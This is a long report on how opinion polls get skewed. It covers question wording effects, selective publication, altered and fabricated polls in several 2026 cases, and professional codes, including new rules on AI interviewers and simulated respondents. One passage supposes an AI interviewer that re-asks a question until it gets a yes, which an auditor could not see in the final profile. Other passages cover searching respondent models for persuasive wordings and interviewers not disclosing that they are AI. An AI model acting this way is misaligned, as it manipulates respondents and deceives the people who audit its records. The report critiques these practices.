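YouGov attributes its results to how much people already think about a subject. About a quarter of the public usually say they don't know whether Britain should leave the human rights convention, but only about one in six don't know whether it should send fighter jets to Ukraine. Inserting a reason into the convention question had a large effect on the answers, while the changes to the Ukraine question had a small one. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this, since a new consideration should weigh more when a person has few others to set against it.

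YouGov changed different things in the two experiments, which weakens the comparison. It used slanted arguments when asking about the convention and a new answer format when asking about Ukraine. To test the explanation, a pollster would have to add equally strong arguments to questions on both subjects. Kellner's similar claim about strongly held opinions needs the same kind of test.

The abortion experiment counts against the simplest form of the claim. Abortion is a very familiar subject, yet asking one other question first moved answers by ten points or more in most countries. People may feel strongly about abortion and still have no settled answer about a married woman who wants no more children. Answers about serious defects, which were more one-sided, hardly moved. Similarly, every American adult had heard of Bill Clinton in 1997, but whether they called him "honest and trustworthy"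 depended on the standard they had in mind, and being asked about Gore first gave them one. The effect of question order seems to depend less on whether people know the subject than on whether they have already decided the particular question.

Attention matters too, as the capitals in the dictator experiment show. As for education, earlier studies had found that less educated people were more affected by questions that appeal to fairness, but Stark and colleagues found no such difference in either of their experiments. If this holds generally, a questioner could not expect educated respondents to be harder to steer.

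### Why these results are not upper limits

Each of these experiments compared two or three versions written in advance, and nobody searched for the version that would change answers the most. Comedy writers wrote Sir Humphrey's questions, which had to be funny. YouGov copied one of its slanted statements from an existing poll and wrote the other as a counterpart. Duffy and Morini were trying to make their question clearer.

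A simple calculation shows how much support a search for favourable wording might add. Suppose there are a hundred acceptable ways to ask about some policy, and the support they produce follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, so that about two-thirds of them give a result within five points of the average. Two versions picked at random will differ by five or six points on average, about the size of many real effects. But the most favourable of ten versions will typically be about eight points above the average, and the most favourable of all hundred will be 12 or 13 points above. The most and least favourable of the hundred will be about 25 points apart. The spread is invented, and real wordings may not follow a bell curve, but the most favourable of many versions will produce more support than a typical one whenever wordings differ at all.

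Finding that version is expensive for a human pollster. Interviewing 100 people on each of 100 versions would take 10,000 interviews, and chance would still shift each result by about five points, as much as the real differences between versions. Some versions would therefore score well only by luck. In this example, the top-scoring version would really be about nine points above the average.

Pollsters could save interviews if they knew in advance which versions would work. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) complained that researchers had catalogued many effects of question form but could not predict them, because they had no general theory of why they happened. The failed explanations of the abortion effect suggest that this is still partly true. If a respondent model predicted answers well enough, its owner would not need a theory. They could try thousands of versions on the model and test only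 the best few on people. The model's mistakes would then limit the search, as luck limits the pollster's.

A questioner who knows something about each respondent could get more people to say yes by choosing the wording for each person. Suppose that 30% of people say yes to either of two versions of a question, 30% say no to both, 20% say yes only to version A and 20% only to version B. A split-ballot experiment would find 50% support for each version, and the researcher would conclude that the wording made no difference. But a questioner who could tell which people respond to which version, and gave each person the right one, would get 70%.

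Nobody has shown that effects cancel out in this way in the experiments with small results, such as the one on "illegally". But the calculation shows that a null result cannot rule out cancellation, because a split ballot compares averages. There is some evidence that people respond differently to the same change. Asking the question about a serious defect first lowered support for abortion by 21 points in one German sample but did not lower it in Japan.

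Some things would limit how far a questioner could shift people's answers by searching for the most effective wording. Published experiments probably overstate the effect of an ordinary wording change, since large effects are more likely to be published. People with settled views may give the same answer whatever the wording, and techniques that work separately may not add up when combined. In the convention experiment, about 20% of people wanted to leave whether they read the neutral question or an argument for staying. That could be the lowest level that wording can produce, but YouGov tried only one such argument.

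## Polls selectively released, altered or invented

A sponsor who can't sway people's answers through question wording can still get a favourable figure by choosing which polls to publish, changing the answers after the interviews, or making up the interviews.

### Publishing the best of several honest polls

Suppose voters are evenly split between two candidates, and one candidate pays for five honest polls of 500 people each. Chance typically shifts each result by about 2.2 points, so the five will differ. On average, the most favourable will put the sponsor at 52.6% and the opponent at 47.4%. If the sponsor publishes only that poll, voters will see a lead of about 5.2 points in a race that is tied.

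| Polls of 500 people paid for | Average gain in the sponsor's share | Average gain in the sponsor's lead | Chance that a sponsor trailing 47% to 53% leads in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | 16% |
| 5 | 2.6 points | 5.2 points | 35% |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 6.9 points | 58% |
| 20 | 4.2 points | 8.4 points | 82% |

If a sponsor runs five polls of a close race and publishes only the most favorable, readers have no way to notice. A poll of 500 people has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and the most favorable of five will still be within that margin of the truth 88% of the time, compared with 95% for a single poll. The sponsor can combine all 2,500 interviews into an estimate accurate to about two points, and so knows that the race is close.

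Averaging many honest polls reduces error, because some are too high and others too low. It does not help when sponsors on one side have each published only the best of five polls, since the average will still be about 2.6 points too high. If both sides do the same, the two biases roughly cancel, unless one side can afford more polls than the other.

A campaign can produce this bias without planning to, by announcing favorable polls and keeping unfavorable ones to itself. Journalists may then choose among the polls that are released. Research Live (2010) reported on an open letter from 19 American campaign pollsters, who wrote that polls with the most dramatic numbers often get the most coverage.

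An AI system that asks one person the same question repeatedly could select among the answers in a similar way. On Zaller and Feldman's account, someone with mixed feelings may answer differently from one day to the next. Suppose such a person says yes 40% of the time, and the system asks up to three times but stops at the first yes. If the answers are independent, it will record a yes 78% of the time. People remember what they said and may stick to it, so the increase would probably be smaller. An auditor could detect the method from a complete log of the questions and answers, but not from the final profile of the person's preferences.

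### Comparing polls with votes

An election result is an independent check on a sponsor's poll, but honest polls can be wrong too. Before Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate in August 2026, most polls predicted that Abdul El-Sayed would beat Haley Stevens by a wide margin. WKAR's *Reveal of fraudulent polling firm revives conversations about the value of polls* (2026) reports that the result was much closer. Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (2026) mentions a similar failure in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. A sponsored poll that overstates its candidate's support by five points may therefore only share an error that independent pollsters also made.

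A fair test would therefore cover many races and compare sponsored polls with independent polls taken at the same time. If selective release were the cause, the sponsored polls would lean towards their sponsors, and small polls would lean further than large ones, because the average gain from publishing the best of five polls falls from 2.6 points to 1.3 when each poll has 2,000 people. If polls of 500 people overstated their sponsors' leads by ten points on average, each sponsor would have had to choose from more than twenty honest polls, so some other method would be more likely.

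Issue polls are harder to check because most issues never go to a referendum. Californians did not vote on SB 1047, so no result shows whether the Chamber of Commerce's 28% or AIPI's 59% was closer to what they would have decided. Even when there is a referendum, it comes after a campaign, and the AIPI poll written with Dean Ball suggests that a majority can shrink as people hear more arguments. If a measure got fewer votes than an early poll had suggested, the poll might have been slanted, people might have changed their minds, or those who voted might have differed from those who answered the poll.

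### Altering answers after the interviews

In August 2026 the Public Sentiment Institute, a firm that polled the Florida primary for governor, admitted changing answers in its own data. FiftyPlusOne, a website that collects polls and uses them to forecast elections, had been investigating the firm. Campaign finance records showed that candidate James Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 for polling on 9 June. The firm released polls of the race on 10 and 30 June without naming a sponsor. In its next poll, in August, the firm stated that no campaign had paid for it.

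These polls overstated Fishback's support compared with both the result and other polls. In a published explanation, the firm said its data had shown Fishback's rival Jay Collins with more than 20%, which it found implausible. It picked out Collins supporters whose profiles resembled those of another candidate's voters and counted them as leaning towards Fishback. In a sample of 500, moving 25 people this way would change the gap between Collins and Fishback by ten points. The firm called the reassignment its most serious error and said it had acted on a suspicion about its text-message panel that its own data contradicted.

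FiftyPlusOne considered this equivalent to falsifying data and permanently banned the firm. It also suspended Patriot Polling, which had published a favourable poll in February without disclosing that the Fishback campaign had paid its chief executive $1,500. The payments are on public record, and the Public Sentiment Institute has admitted moving the voters. Nothing published shows that Fishback's campaign asked for the change, although the institute had an evident interest in pleasing a client.

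### Austria: the "Beinschab tool"

In the Austrian case, prosecutors suspect that Sebastian Kurz, then foreign minister, and his closest allies used polls to turn opinion in his favour so that they could take over the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) and the chancellery. Kurier's *ÖVP-Inseratencausa* (2026) describes the prosecutors' account. Thomas Schmid, the top official at the finance ministry, allegedly arranged for the pollster Sabine Beinschab to produce doctored surveys, which the tabloid *Österreich* published while Kurz was rising to the party leadership. The ministry allegedly paid for the surveys with public money and placed advertisements with the newspaper's publisher in return.

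The prosecutors finished the first part of a report on their evidence on 30 July 2026. It runs to 1,435 pages and covers January 2016 to July 2018. According to this report, Beinschab carried out six rounds of polls in 2016, and Schmid or the ministry's spokesman decided what they should contain. From that autumn, the ministry commissioned 14 official studies from her, and the prosecutors say she hid the cost of unofficial polls in the bills for those studies.

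Schmid and Beinschab have confessed and are cooperating as witnesses. Schmid says he acted on Kurz's instructions, which Kurz denies. A witness who hopes for lenient treatment has a reason to blame someone more senior, so it matters whether documents support him. Lindorfer (2026), in *Neuer WKStA-Bericht*, explains that the WKStA report compares the two witnesses' statements with the seized data to establish what each suspect did and what can be proved. Emails and messages document the dealings between the pollsters, the ministry and the newspaper in detail. They support the existence of the arrangement better than Schmid's word alone supports the claim that Kurz ordered it.

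Published accounts give less detail about how the figures changed. The clearest example involves Sophie Karmasin, a pollster and former family minister who prosecutors believe originated the system. Kleine Zeitung's *Sophie Karmasin* reports that she allegedly told Beinschab to clear all questions and results with her, and to raise the figure for public support of an autumn school holiday. Her lawyer says she knew of no unlawful financing and that commissions like hers are normal in the industry. A court has given her a suspended sentence for a separate offence, inducing agreements that restricted competition.

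Kurz resigned as chancellor in October 2021, three days after investigators searched the chancellery. On 9 October 2026, *Umfrage-Causa* (Richter, 2026) described the investigation as long and without a breakthrough. Kleine Zeitung expected Kurz and others to be tried, but no court had yet ruled on whether he had any part in altering polls.

### South Korea: free polls for a candidate

South Korean courts have reached verdicts over polls that Myung Tae-kyun, a self-described power broker, supplied to Yoon Suk Yeol before Yoon won the presidency in March 2022. A special counsel, an independent prosecutor appointed for the investigation, accused Yoon of conspiring with his wife, Kim Keon Hee, to receive 58 polls worth about 270 million won ($202,000) without paying. The charge was accepting an illegal political donation, so prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone had altered a figure.

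In July 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon over 14 of the polls and sentenced him to two years in prison and Myung to 18 months. In explaining Myung's sentence, the court said he "had designed or skewed some of the surveys to favor Yoon", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon gets two years in free poll case*. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to 2 years over free polls, nomination deal* reports that the court also found Kim had let Myung decide the polls' timing, content and method, and whether to publish them. Someone with that authority could release polls selectively without changing any answers.

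On 7 October the Seoul High Court overturned both convictions. It held that the polls were part of Myung's political advice and had no value it could convert into money, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon acquitted as appeals court rules free polls were not political funds* explains. It also found no evidence that Yoon and his wife had agreed with Myung to receive polls for free. These reasons concern payment, not whether the polls were skewed. The trial court's remark about skewing remains on record, but that court made it to support a sentence that has since been overturned.

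The special counsel's team said it would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court acquits ex-President Yoon in 'free opinion polls' case* (2026). Two courts had already acquitted Kim of the same charge in a separate trial, and she was awaiting the Supreme Court's ruling. Later in October the High Court also acquitted Seoul's mayor, Oh Se-hoon, whom a lower court had fined 10 million won for allegedly asking a supporter to pay for polls. His case could still go to the Supreme Court, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul mayor's acquittal offers chance for PPP housecleaning* (2026).

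Myung supplied 36 of the 58 polls for publication and 22 for private use. Skewing a private poll would only have misled his client, so a sponsor who wanted to influence voters would have had reason to skew only the published ones. Comparing published and private polls taken at about the same time might show whether someone skewed the published ones. Press reports of the case have not included such a comparison.

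### Median Strategies

Median Strategies, whose poll misled Karen Bass's campaign in Los Angeles, invented results for three races. According to the Washington Examiner's *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report showing large lead*, one poll gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead in the Wisconsin Democratic primary for governor, which she lost.

Most of the large poll trackers, websites that collect published polls and often average them, never included these polls. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) report in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* that Median Strategies had not said who ran it and did not reply when The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne asked. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, also noticed that the company did not name the source of its voter list. But she admitted that her checks could fail, because the company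 could have invented plausible answers to her questions.

Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old graduate, later told The Guardian that he had run the company alone to see whether fake polls could spread easily, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. The Daily Wire adds that he built the company's website with AI and apologised to the campaigns of Bass, her opponent and Hong. On 19 August AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication as a serious breach of ethics. It advised journalists to ask how a poll was carried out, especially when the results are surprising.

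Within fifteen minutes of the company's post about the Los Angeles poll, the price of a contract that paid out if Bass won rose from about 63 cents to 65 on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Few people had been trading on the race, so a handful of buyers could have caused the change. Median Strategies claimed that nobody involved had bet on any of the races.

### Wedgewood Polling

Wedgewood Polling succeeded where Median Strategies had failed, by answering the trackers' questions. It appeared in June 2026 and published polls of important Senate, House and governor's races. When FiftyPlusOne asked who worked there, Wedgewood named two men, and FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one had worked in polling before. Hot Air's *Too Lefty Not to Check* (2026) quotes FiftyPlusOne's explanation that experienced pollsters often leave a firm, set up their own and pay for a few polls to build a reputation.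 The New York Times had asked about staff, methods and funding. At VoteHub, another tracker, the head of data science spoke to Wedgewood's chief pollster, who said he was a college student with some polling experience. *Pollster Cited By NY Times, Other Outlets Admits It’s Fake* (Stieber, 2026) reports that the head of data science gave the student the benefit of the doubt because he had once been in the same position himself.

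All these checks relied on what the company said about itself. A check of its data finally exposed it. According to Ynetnews, FiftyPlusOne received a tip and asked for the raw answers to a poll of the Mississippi Senate race. The sample matched the state's electorate unusually well for a poll on Pollfish, the online platform that Wedgewood claimed to have used. FiftyPlusOne then paid for its own Pollfish poll with the same questionnaire. The real answers had patterns in their timestamps and technical identifiers that Wedgewood's data lacked.

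When FiftyPlusOne asked it to comment, Wedgewood admitted on 20 October that it had made up nearly all its polls. It said that only one, in Nebraska, was real, and that the project was an experiment to expose poor vetting. The timing and the donations it had collected for its polls make this explanation hard to believe. Corwin Smidt, a political scientist at Michigan State University, told WKAR that he did not trust it, given how much the company had advertised its results. He pointed out that anyone who publishes a poll can profit by betting on the market's reaction, though he did not claim that Wedgewood had.

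The New York Times removed 15 Wedgewood polls from its tracker, and Decision Desk HQ removed 17 from its own. Innovating for the Public Good had been monitoring how seven AI and search services answered voters' questions about 63 races. It reports in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) that Wedgewood, the fake pollster, appeared in answers about 15 of them.

The invented figures did not stand out, because most were close to those of real polls. The forecaster Nate Silver calculated that Wedgewood's results were about one point more favourable to Democrats than the consensus, according to The Western Journal's *Polling Group Trusted by Mainstream Outlets Admits Its Polls Were Fake* (2026). Removing them therefore changed forecasts little: Decision Desk HQ's forecast of seats in Congress stayed the same, and The Economist's estimate of the Democrats' chance of winning the Mississippi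 seat fell from 7.1% to 5.5%, according to Blaze News' *'DON'T TRUST THE POLLS'* (2026). If a fabricator copies the consensus and adds a point for one side, comparing its polls with other polls or with the election result will seldom expose the fabrication.

### Did a false 9% end a campaign?

The most serious claim of harm comes from Mallory McMorrow, a state senator who was running against El-Sayed and Stevens in Michigan. On 29 June Wedgewood published a poll that put her on 9%. She suspended her campaign six days later. McMorrow says the poll contradicted her campaign's own polling, that donations dried up, and that reporters kept asking whether she would withdraw. Jennifer Holdsworth, who ran a group that supported her, said several donors had cited the poll when they stopped giving.

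This is plausible, and part of it does not depend on how voters reacted. Donors and reporters act on published polls, as the 19 campaign pollsters warned in 2010, and a candidate can run out of money before anyone votes. But the evidence is mainly the word of McMorrow and her allies, as it was for many of the push polls. Donors who had already lost confidence may also have used the poll as an excuse to stop giving.

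Measuring the poll's effect would require knowing what would have happened without it. Other pollsters also had McMorrow trailing, though perhaps by less, and Holdsworth herself said that opponents were outspending the campaign by about $80 million. Daily donation records could show whether donations fell sharply after 29 June, and whether they had fallen as much after earlier bad polls. That would be better evidence than anyone has published, but other news that week could also have caused a drop. Smidt was sympathetic to McMorrow but not fully convinced that the poll was to blame.

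Even if Wedgewood did drive her out, nobody can say whether she would have won. The real polls were off by a wide margin in the race between the two remaining candidates, so they are a poor guide to how she would have done against them.

The day after Wedgewood's admission, AAPOR (2026) again condemned fabricated polls. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, warned them that airing fake polls could break rules against news distortion and hoaxes. In the same statement, printed in The Western Journal's *Polling Industry's Collapse Continues*, he also attacked "Suppression Polls" that he said were designed to discourage voters. That category could include real polls whose results one side dislikes. Outlook India (2026) reports that another commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected to punishing broadcasters who report public polls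 in good faith, and that legal observers doubted whether the FCC had the authority to intervene. Carr's warning applied only to broadcasters, but Wedgewood had gained its credibility from the websites that listed its polls.

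## Professional codes and laws against disguised and biased surveys

AAPOR condemned the invented polls of 2026, but it could do little else to the people behind them. Most rules against rigged surveys come from associations that researchers choose to join. New Hampshire passed a law against disguised calls, but for some years it mainly caught people it wasn't aimed at.

The rules clearly forbid persuasion and selling disguised as research, and they set out in detail what pollsters must publish about how they got a result. They also call for fair questions, but only in vague terms.

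### Persuasion and selling disguised as research

AAPOR members promise in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) not to conduct "sales, fundraising, or political campaigning" under the guise of research. AAPOR's *Condemned Survey Practices* describes sellers who use survey questions to find out how easily people give in to sales pressure, then call back the promising ones.

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), whose members run campaigns, took a similar position. In December 1995 its ethics committee agreed unanimously that push polls broke its rule against corrupting or degrading political campaigning. The following May, 31 leading pollsters from both parties wrote to condemn the practice, and the board endorsed their letter, which is preserved in AAPC's *Statement on Push Polling*. Most of the differences they listed between push polls and real polls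 match AAPOR's signs of a push poll, though they put the typical push-poll call at only 30 to 60 seconds. The pollsters, who had an obvious interest in saying so, also wrote that to their knowledge no legitimate polling firm ran push polls.

The consultants' rule condemns persuasion calls that pose as surveys, hide the sponsor, or give voters false or misleading information. The anonymous calls against Jeb Bush in 1994 would have broken it, although they were not push polls. The association considers other persuasion by telephone legitimate, and some consultants sell it.

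The most precise definition of "non-research activity" is in ICC/ESOMAR (2025), a code that the International Chamber of Commerce publishes with ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise the code. It defines the term as direct action towards a person whose data the researcher has collected or analysed, with the intent to change that person's attitudes, opinions or actions. Researchers must tell people about any such activity before the questions begin and get separate consent for it. A company that surveyed its customers and then used each person's answers to sell them something would need that consent, as would an AI interviewer that collected opinions for a study and then used them to change the respondent's mind. An AI shopping assistant also asks people what they want and then tries to influence what they buy,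 but it doesn't claim to be doing research, so the code does not obviously apply to it.

All these rules depend on the questioner's intent, which investigators have to infer from signs like those that distinguish push polls from message tests.

AAPOR lets researchers withhold the sponsor's name from respondents if revealing it could bias the answers, provided they say that they are withholding something and make no false claims. The interviewers who named Bush's polling firm in South Carolina in 2000, but not his campaign, could have met that standard. Callers who claimed to come from an invented research company broke it, because that claim was false.

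### What pollsters must publish

When AAPOR members release a poll result, they must immediately publish the sponsor's name, the dates, the number of interviews, how they found and weighted the sample, and the exact wording of the questions. They must also publish any earlier material in the interview that could reasonably be expected to influence the answers. The Chamber of Commerce's question on SB 1047 followed one about $400 billion of investment, so the rule would cover both. The Chamber's pollster published both, which shows that a poll can meet this requirement and still be slanted.

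The British Polling Council has similar rules. Its *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires member companies to publish full tables within two working days or supply them on request, with every question in the order interviewers asked it. Polls on how people will vote must also include a warning, based on recent general elections, that there is a nine-in-ten chance that a party's true support is within four points of the poll's figure, and a two-in-three chance that it is within two. Pollsters couldn't write such a warning for most issue polls, because there are no election results to compare them with.

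The British rule requires pollsters to name the client who commissioned the poll. AAPOR also requires them to name the original source of the funds if that is someone else. In January 2024 *The Daily Telegraph* published the first results of a large YouGov poll that estimated the outcome in each constituency, and a controversy followed over who had commissioned it. The British Polling Council's *YouGov MRP poll for Conservative Britain Alliance* named the client in its title. Readers can tell from such a name which side paid, but not who supplied the money.

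Selective release is harder to regulate because AAPOR also requires members to keep a client's findings private unless the client agrees to publish them. If a company carries out five honest polls for a candidate, who publishes only the most favorable one, the company has promised to keep the other four secret. But it has also promised not to let anyone draw conclusions that its data contradict, even by staying silent, and the code does not make clear which promise takes priority.

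The other two bodies address the problem more directly. ICC/ESOMAR makes the researcher and the client jointly responsible for avoiding "undue selectivity", but doesn't define how much is undue. The British Polling Council has the strongest of the three rules. It generally lets clients keep unpublished findings private, but requires the pollster to release any that cast doubt on the published ones. The rule seems to be written for a client who publishes part of one survey, and it is unclear whether it also covers a second survey. A sponsor could get around it anyway by spreading five polls among five companies, since no company would know about the others.

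### What counts as a fair question

None of these codes defines a leading question. AAPOR members promise not to "knowingly select research tools and methods of analysis that yield misleading conclusions", and to give a balanced account of their results. ICC/ESOMAR requires researchers to be objective and to follow accepted scientific methods. The British Polling Council has no rule on this, since it does not judge methods and aims to let readers judge polls for themselves.

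The vagueness is reasonable, because if a split-ballot experiment can't show which of two wordings is correct, an ethics committee can't either. A judge in an advertising case at least has a specific question to answer, such as whether viewers thought the shampoo commercial described a comparison.

AAPOR's rule is easier to apply if it concerns how the pollster chose the question. A pollster who tried ten wordings, saw that nine gave the client 45% and published the tenth, which gave 57%, would have knowingly selected a misleading tool. But only the unpublished tests would prove it. AAPOR does not require members to publish wordings they tried and dropped, and the client can ask the pollster to keep them private. Requiring pollsters to publish every wording they tested would expose this kind of selection without anyone having to decide which question was neutral.

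### When a machine asks or answers

Companies already use AI for both sides of an interview. In *It's kind of like magic*, Key (2026) describes a demonstration of Charlotte, a voice interviewer made by the British company Prime Radiant, which responds to each answer and uses it to choose the next question. The co-founder of a rival company claims that such interviewers can triple the richness of what people tell them, but admits that some respondents refuse to talk to a chatbot. Other companies sell simulated respondents, which are models that predict people's answers, and clients use the predictions in place of real answers. In March 2026, Axios cited a figure for the share of people who trust their doctors and nurses without at first disclosing that it came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru.

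AAPOR was already revising its code, as it does every five years. It sent members the proposed changes on 25 March in its *Call for Comments* (2026). The new version, dated June, reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. ICC and ESOMAR updated their code in 2025.

| | AAPOR, 2026 | ICC/ESOMAR, 2025 | British Polling Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conducts the interview | Publish that it did, its instructions and script, and how people checked its work | Tell respondents at the start if a synthetic persona is asking; tell the client; tell the public if AI played a significant role | Publish the method of interviewing; no rule specific to AI |
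| A model replaces respondents | Do not call the result a poll; label the data, explain how the model produced them, and report how many people took part | Tell the client; tell the public if it played a significant role, and how far people oversaw it | No specific rule |
| AI helps to choose the questions | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The last column is based on the British Polling Council's published overview of its rules, which doesn't mention AI. The council's president had raised the subject in a report to members, but according to the minutes the meeting ran out of time, and a member followed it up in writing.

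Only ICC/ESOMAR has an explicit rule about telling respondents that they are dealing with AI. The rule covers a "synthetic persona", a digital representation that mimics real people, and an interviewer with a human name and a human-sounding voice appears to qualify. AAPOR's disclosures about AI are for readers of the results. Its members must answer respondents' questions truthfully and not mislead them unnecessarily, so they could hardly deny that a machine was calling, but the code does not clearly require them to mention it. Companies have a reason not to mention it, because some people refuse to talk to a chatbot.

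AAPOR's requirement to publish the instructions given to a chatbot is an advance, because those instructions are where a sponsor could most easily introduce bias. But they may not show what any one person was asked. Printing a question once is enough when a human interviewer reads the same wording to everyone, but an AI interviewer like Charlotte may ask each person different questions from one set of instructions. Some of those questions could be leading even if the instructions were fair, so readers would need the transcripts to check. AAPOR's members expect one another to share their data on request, with identifying details removed, but they may withhold it for up to a year.

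The bottom row of the table shows the most serious gap. A sponsor can search for a favourable wording on a respondent model before interviewing anyone. AAPOR requires researchers to disclose AI used for "data collection or data processing", and its examples are generating responses, interviewing, cleaning data, producing estimates and coding answers. ICC/ESOMAR lists sampling, deployment, analysis and interpretation. Writing the question comes before most of those steps, so the sponsor could make every required disclosure without mentioning the search. The promise not to knowingly choose misleading methods would still apply, but anyone trying to prove a breach would need the records of the search.

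### What happens to those who break the rules

The best-known AAPOR case concerns the Republican pollster Frank Luntz. Before the 1994 elections, Republican candidates for the House of Representatives campaigned on the Contract with America, a list of bills they promised to bring to a vote. Luntz said his research showed that at least 60% of the public favoured each element. When people asked how he got the figures, he would not tell them.

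A member of AAPOR complained, and the association opened an inquiry in January 1996. AAPOR (1997) reported that Luntz ignored its requests for about a year, then supplied partial information but refused to let AAPOR publish any of it. He argued that the results were proprietary, although he had been discussing them in public for almost two years. In April 1997, AAPOR announced that he had violated its code.

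AAPOR's finding concerned secrecy. It did not rule that the 60% was wrong, and could not fairly have done so without showing the public the questions. The questions would have been worth seeing because some wordings can easily produce majorities of that size, as the British polls on press regulation show. The announcement came almost two and a half years after the election, and AAPOR could not expel Luntz because he was not a member.

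AAPOR handled Strategic Vision, an Atlanta company, in much the same way. After polls wrongly predicted the result of the 2008 Democratic primary in New Hampshire, AAPOR asked 21 organisations how they had conducted their surveys. Strategic Vision repeatedly refused to release essential facts about its polls in New Hampshire and Wisconsin. Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure* reports that after a formal complaint, the company's chief executive gave partial answers that left out response rates and weighting. AAPOR found the company in breach, but the chair of its standards committee stressed that the inquiry had not addressed the accuracy of the polls or the company's integrity.

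In February 2017 Donald Trump's campaign circulated a web questionnaire called the Mainstream Media Accountability Survey, which ended by asking for a donation. AAPOR (2017) condemned fundraising under the guise of a survey and quoted the rule against it in its code. The statement did not criticise the questions or announce a formal finding against the campaign. AAPOR said it had reviewed similar complaints before and sent letters asking organisations to stop. Its standards committee was now looking for more effective methods, so the letters had evidently not worked well.

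Anyone can file a complaint about anyone. Under procedures AAPOR adopted in 2009, three to five members investigate, and their names stay secret. The governing council then votes, and the accused can ask for a hearing. The council can censure a member, publicly or privately, or suspend or expel them. Censure is the most severe penalty listed for nonmembers like Luntz. Even expulsion may do a member little harm, since members promise never to cite their membership as proof of competence. If the council censures somebody privately, it tells the complainant only that it will take no public action, so published cases can't show how often AAPOR has found violations.

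The AAPC can reprimand, censure, suspend or expel its members, and says discipline is mainly meant to educate. ICC/ESOMAR also tries to reach sponsors. Its code makes researchers responsible for getting their clients to agree to follow it, and encourages them to put that agreement in the contract. If they do, a sponsor who belongs to no association may face a dispute with its own pollster for breaking the code, but only if the pollster chooses to pursue one.

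A 2026 dispute in Britain tested whether an association would punish one of its own members. *The Times* and *The Daily Telegraph* published the results of three polls by JL Partners, a member of the British Polling Council. According to *The cost of concealment* (2026), an opinion article in The House by the head of a public relations institute, the polls were for Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, and the newspapers did not mention this. The council concluded on 4 September that its rule on naming the client had clearly been broken. The council and the Market Research Society, another professional body, opened inquiries.

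*Farage knows what a poll is worth* (Monaghan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to Reform, reports that the polls cost £32,500 and that the money came through an American company set up by undercover journalists, who posed as a supporter and his rich father. Reform denies wrongdoing and says that one of Farage's advisers commissioned the polls personally. JL Partners stands by the accuracy of its research but admits weaknesses in its procedures. The council can suspend or expel members, but seven weeks after its statement JL Partners was still on the membership list.

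Monaghan also relates POLITICO's account of a leaked council meeting. The council's president, Jane Green, reportedly called it "essentially a club" and warned that its officers might lose their homes if a company sued over a penalty. Another participant said the council's income was £4,000, while the companies at the meeting had a combined turnover of hundreds of millions of pounds. These remarks are third-hand, but they suggest why a professional body, unlike a court or legislature, might identify a breach within days and then hesitate to punish it.

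### New Hampshire's law on push polls

New Hampshire holds an early presidential primary, and its voters get many political calls. Its law allowed push polls but required the caller to tell the voter which candidate the call was for or against and to give a telephone number. The state could seek civil penalties from callers who broke these rules.

The law's definition of a push poll also covered ordinary message tests. A call was a push poll if the caller was acting for or against a candidate, asked questions that conveyed information about an opponent's character, status or record, and sounded like an independent survey. The definition did not take into account how many voters received the call or what the caller did with the answers. A message test has to convey information about the opponent, because the campaign wants to see how voters react to it. It also has to sound independent, because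 people who know which side is calling may answer differently, so obeying the law by naming the candidate at the start would have spoiled the survey.

One of the state's settlements, for $20,000, concerned calls to 529 households, and another, for $15,000, concerned a script for 400 calls. Both come to about $38 a call. Call counts that small are typical of a message test, so the callers were probably doing research.

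The attorney general's next case began in September 2010, when voters reported polling calls with negative content about Ann McLane Kuster, a candidate for Congress. After investigating, the attorney general concluded that the committee of Kuster's opponent, Charles Bass, had conducted push polls without the required disclosures, and sought penalties. According to Justia's summary of *New Hampshire Attorney General v. Bass Victory Committee*, the trial court dismissed the case because the Federal Election Campaign Act, the national law on campaign finance, overrode the state's disclosure rule, and New Hampshire's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces the national law, had taken a similar view in a 2012 advisory opinion about calls concerning federal candidates. Because the national law settled the case, the courts did not have to decide whether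 the calls were research.

The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the definition of push-polling* (2014), which had sponsors from both parties, rewrote the state's definition. In a race for president, governor or Congress, a call that sounds like an independent survey counts as a push poll only if it belongs to a series of more than 2,000 connected calls of under two minutes each. The threshold falls to 500 calls for the state senate and local offices, and to 200 for the state's house of representatives.

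The 529 calls and the 400 would both have fallen far below the threshold for a race for governor or Congress. The amendment also exempted genuine research, defined as work that involves no selling and no attempt to influence the participants. This expressly includes testing how randomly selected people react to positive or negative information about a candidate. The amendment made the duties stricter for callers who still qualify as push pollsters. Before asking anything about a candidate, they must tell the voter that the call is a "paid political advertisement" and name the organisations making it and paying for it. They could still read out the accusations, but the voter would know that the call was not a poll.

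The new definition has its own weaknesses. It still includes federal elections, although the Bass ruling gives campaigns in those elections a strong defence. It also relies on the length of a call, which an automated caller could stretch at little cost. If such a caller talked to every voter in the state for three minutes each, none of the calls would count towards the 2,000, even if their only purpose was persuasion. The caller would not need the research exemption.

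### Does disclosure make polls better, or readers wiser?

The polling bodies rely mainly on disclosure, but their rules cite no study showing that it works. The British Polling Council aims to give readers an adequate basis for judging polls, and says it does not itself judge or guarantee their quality.

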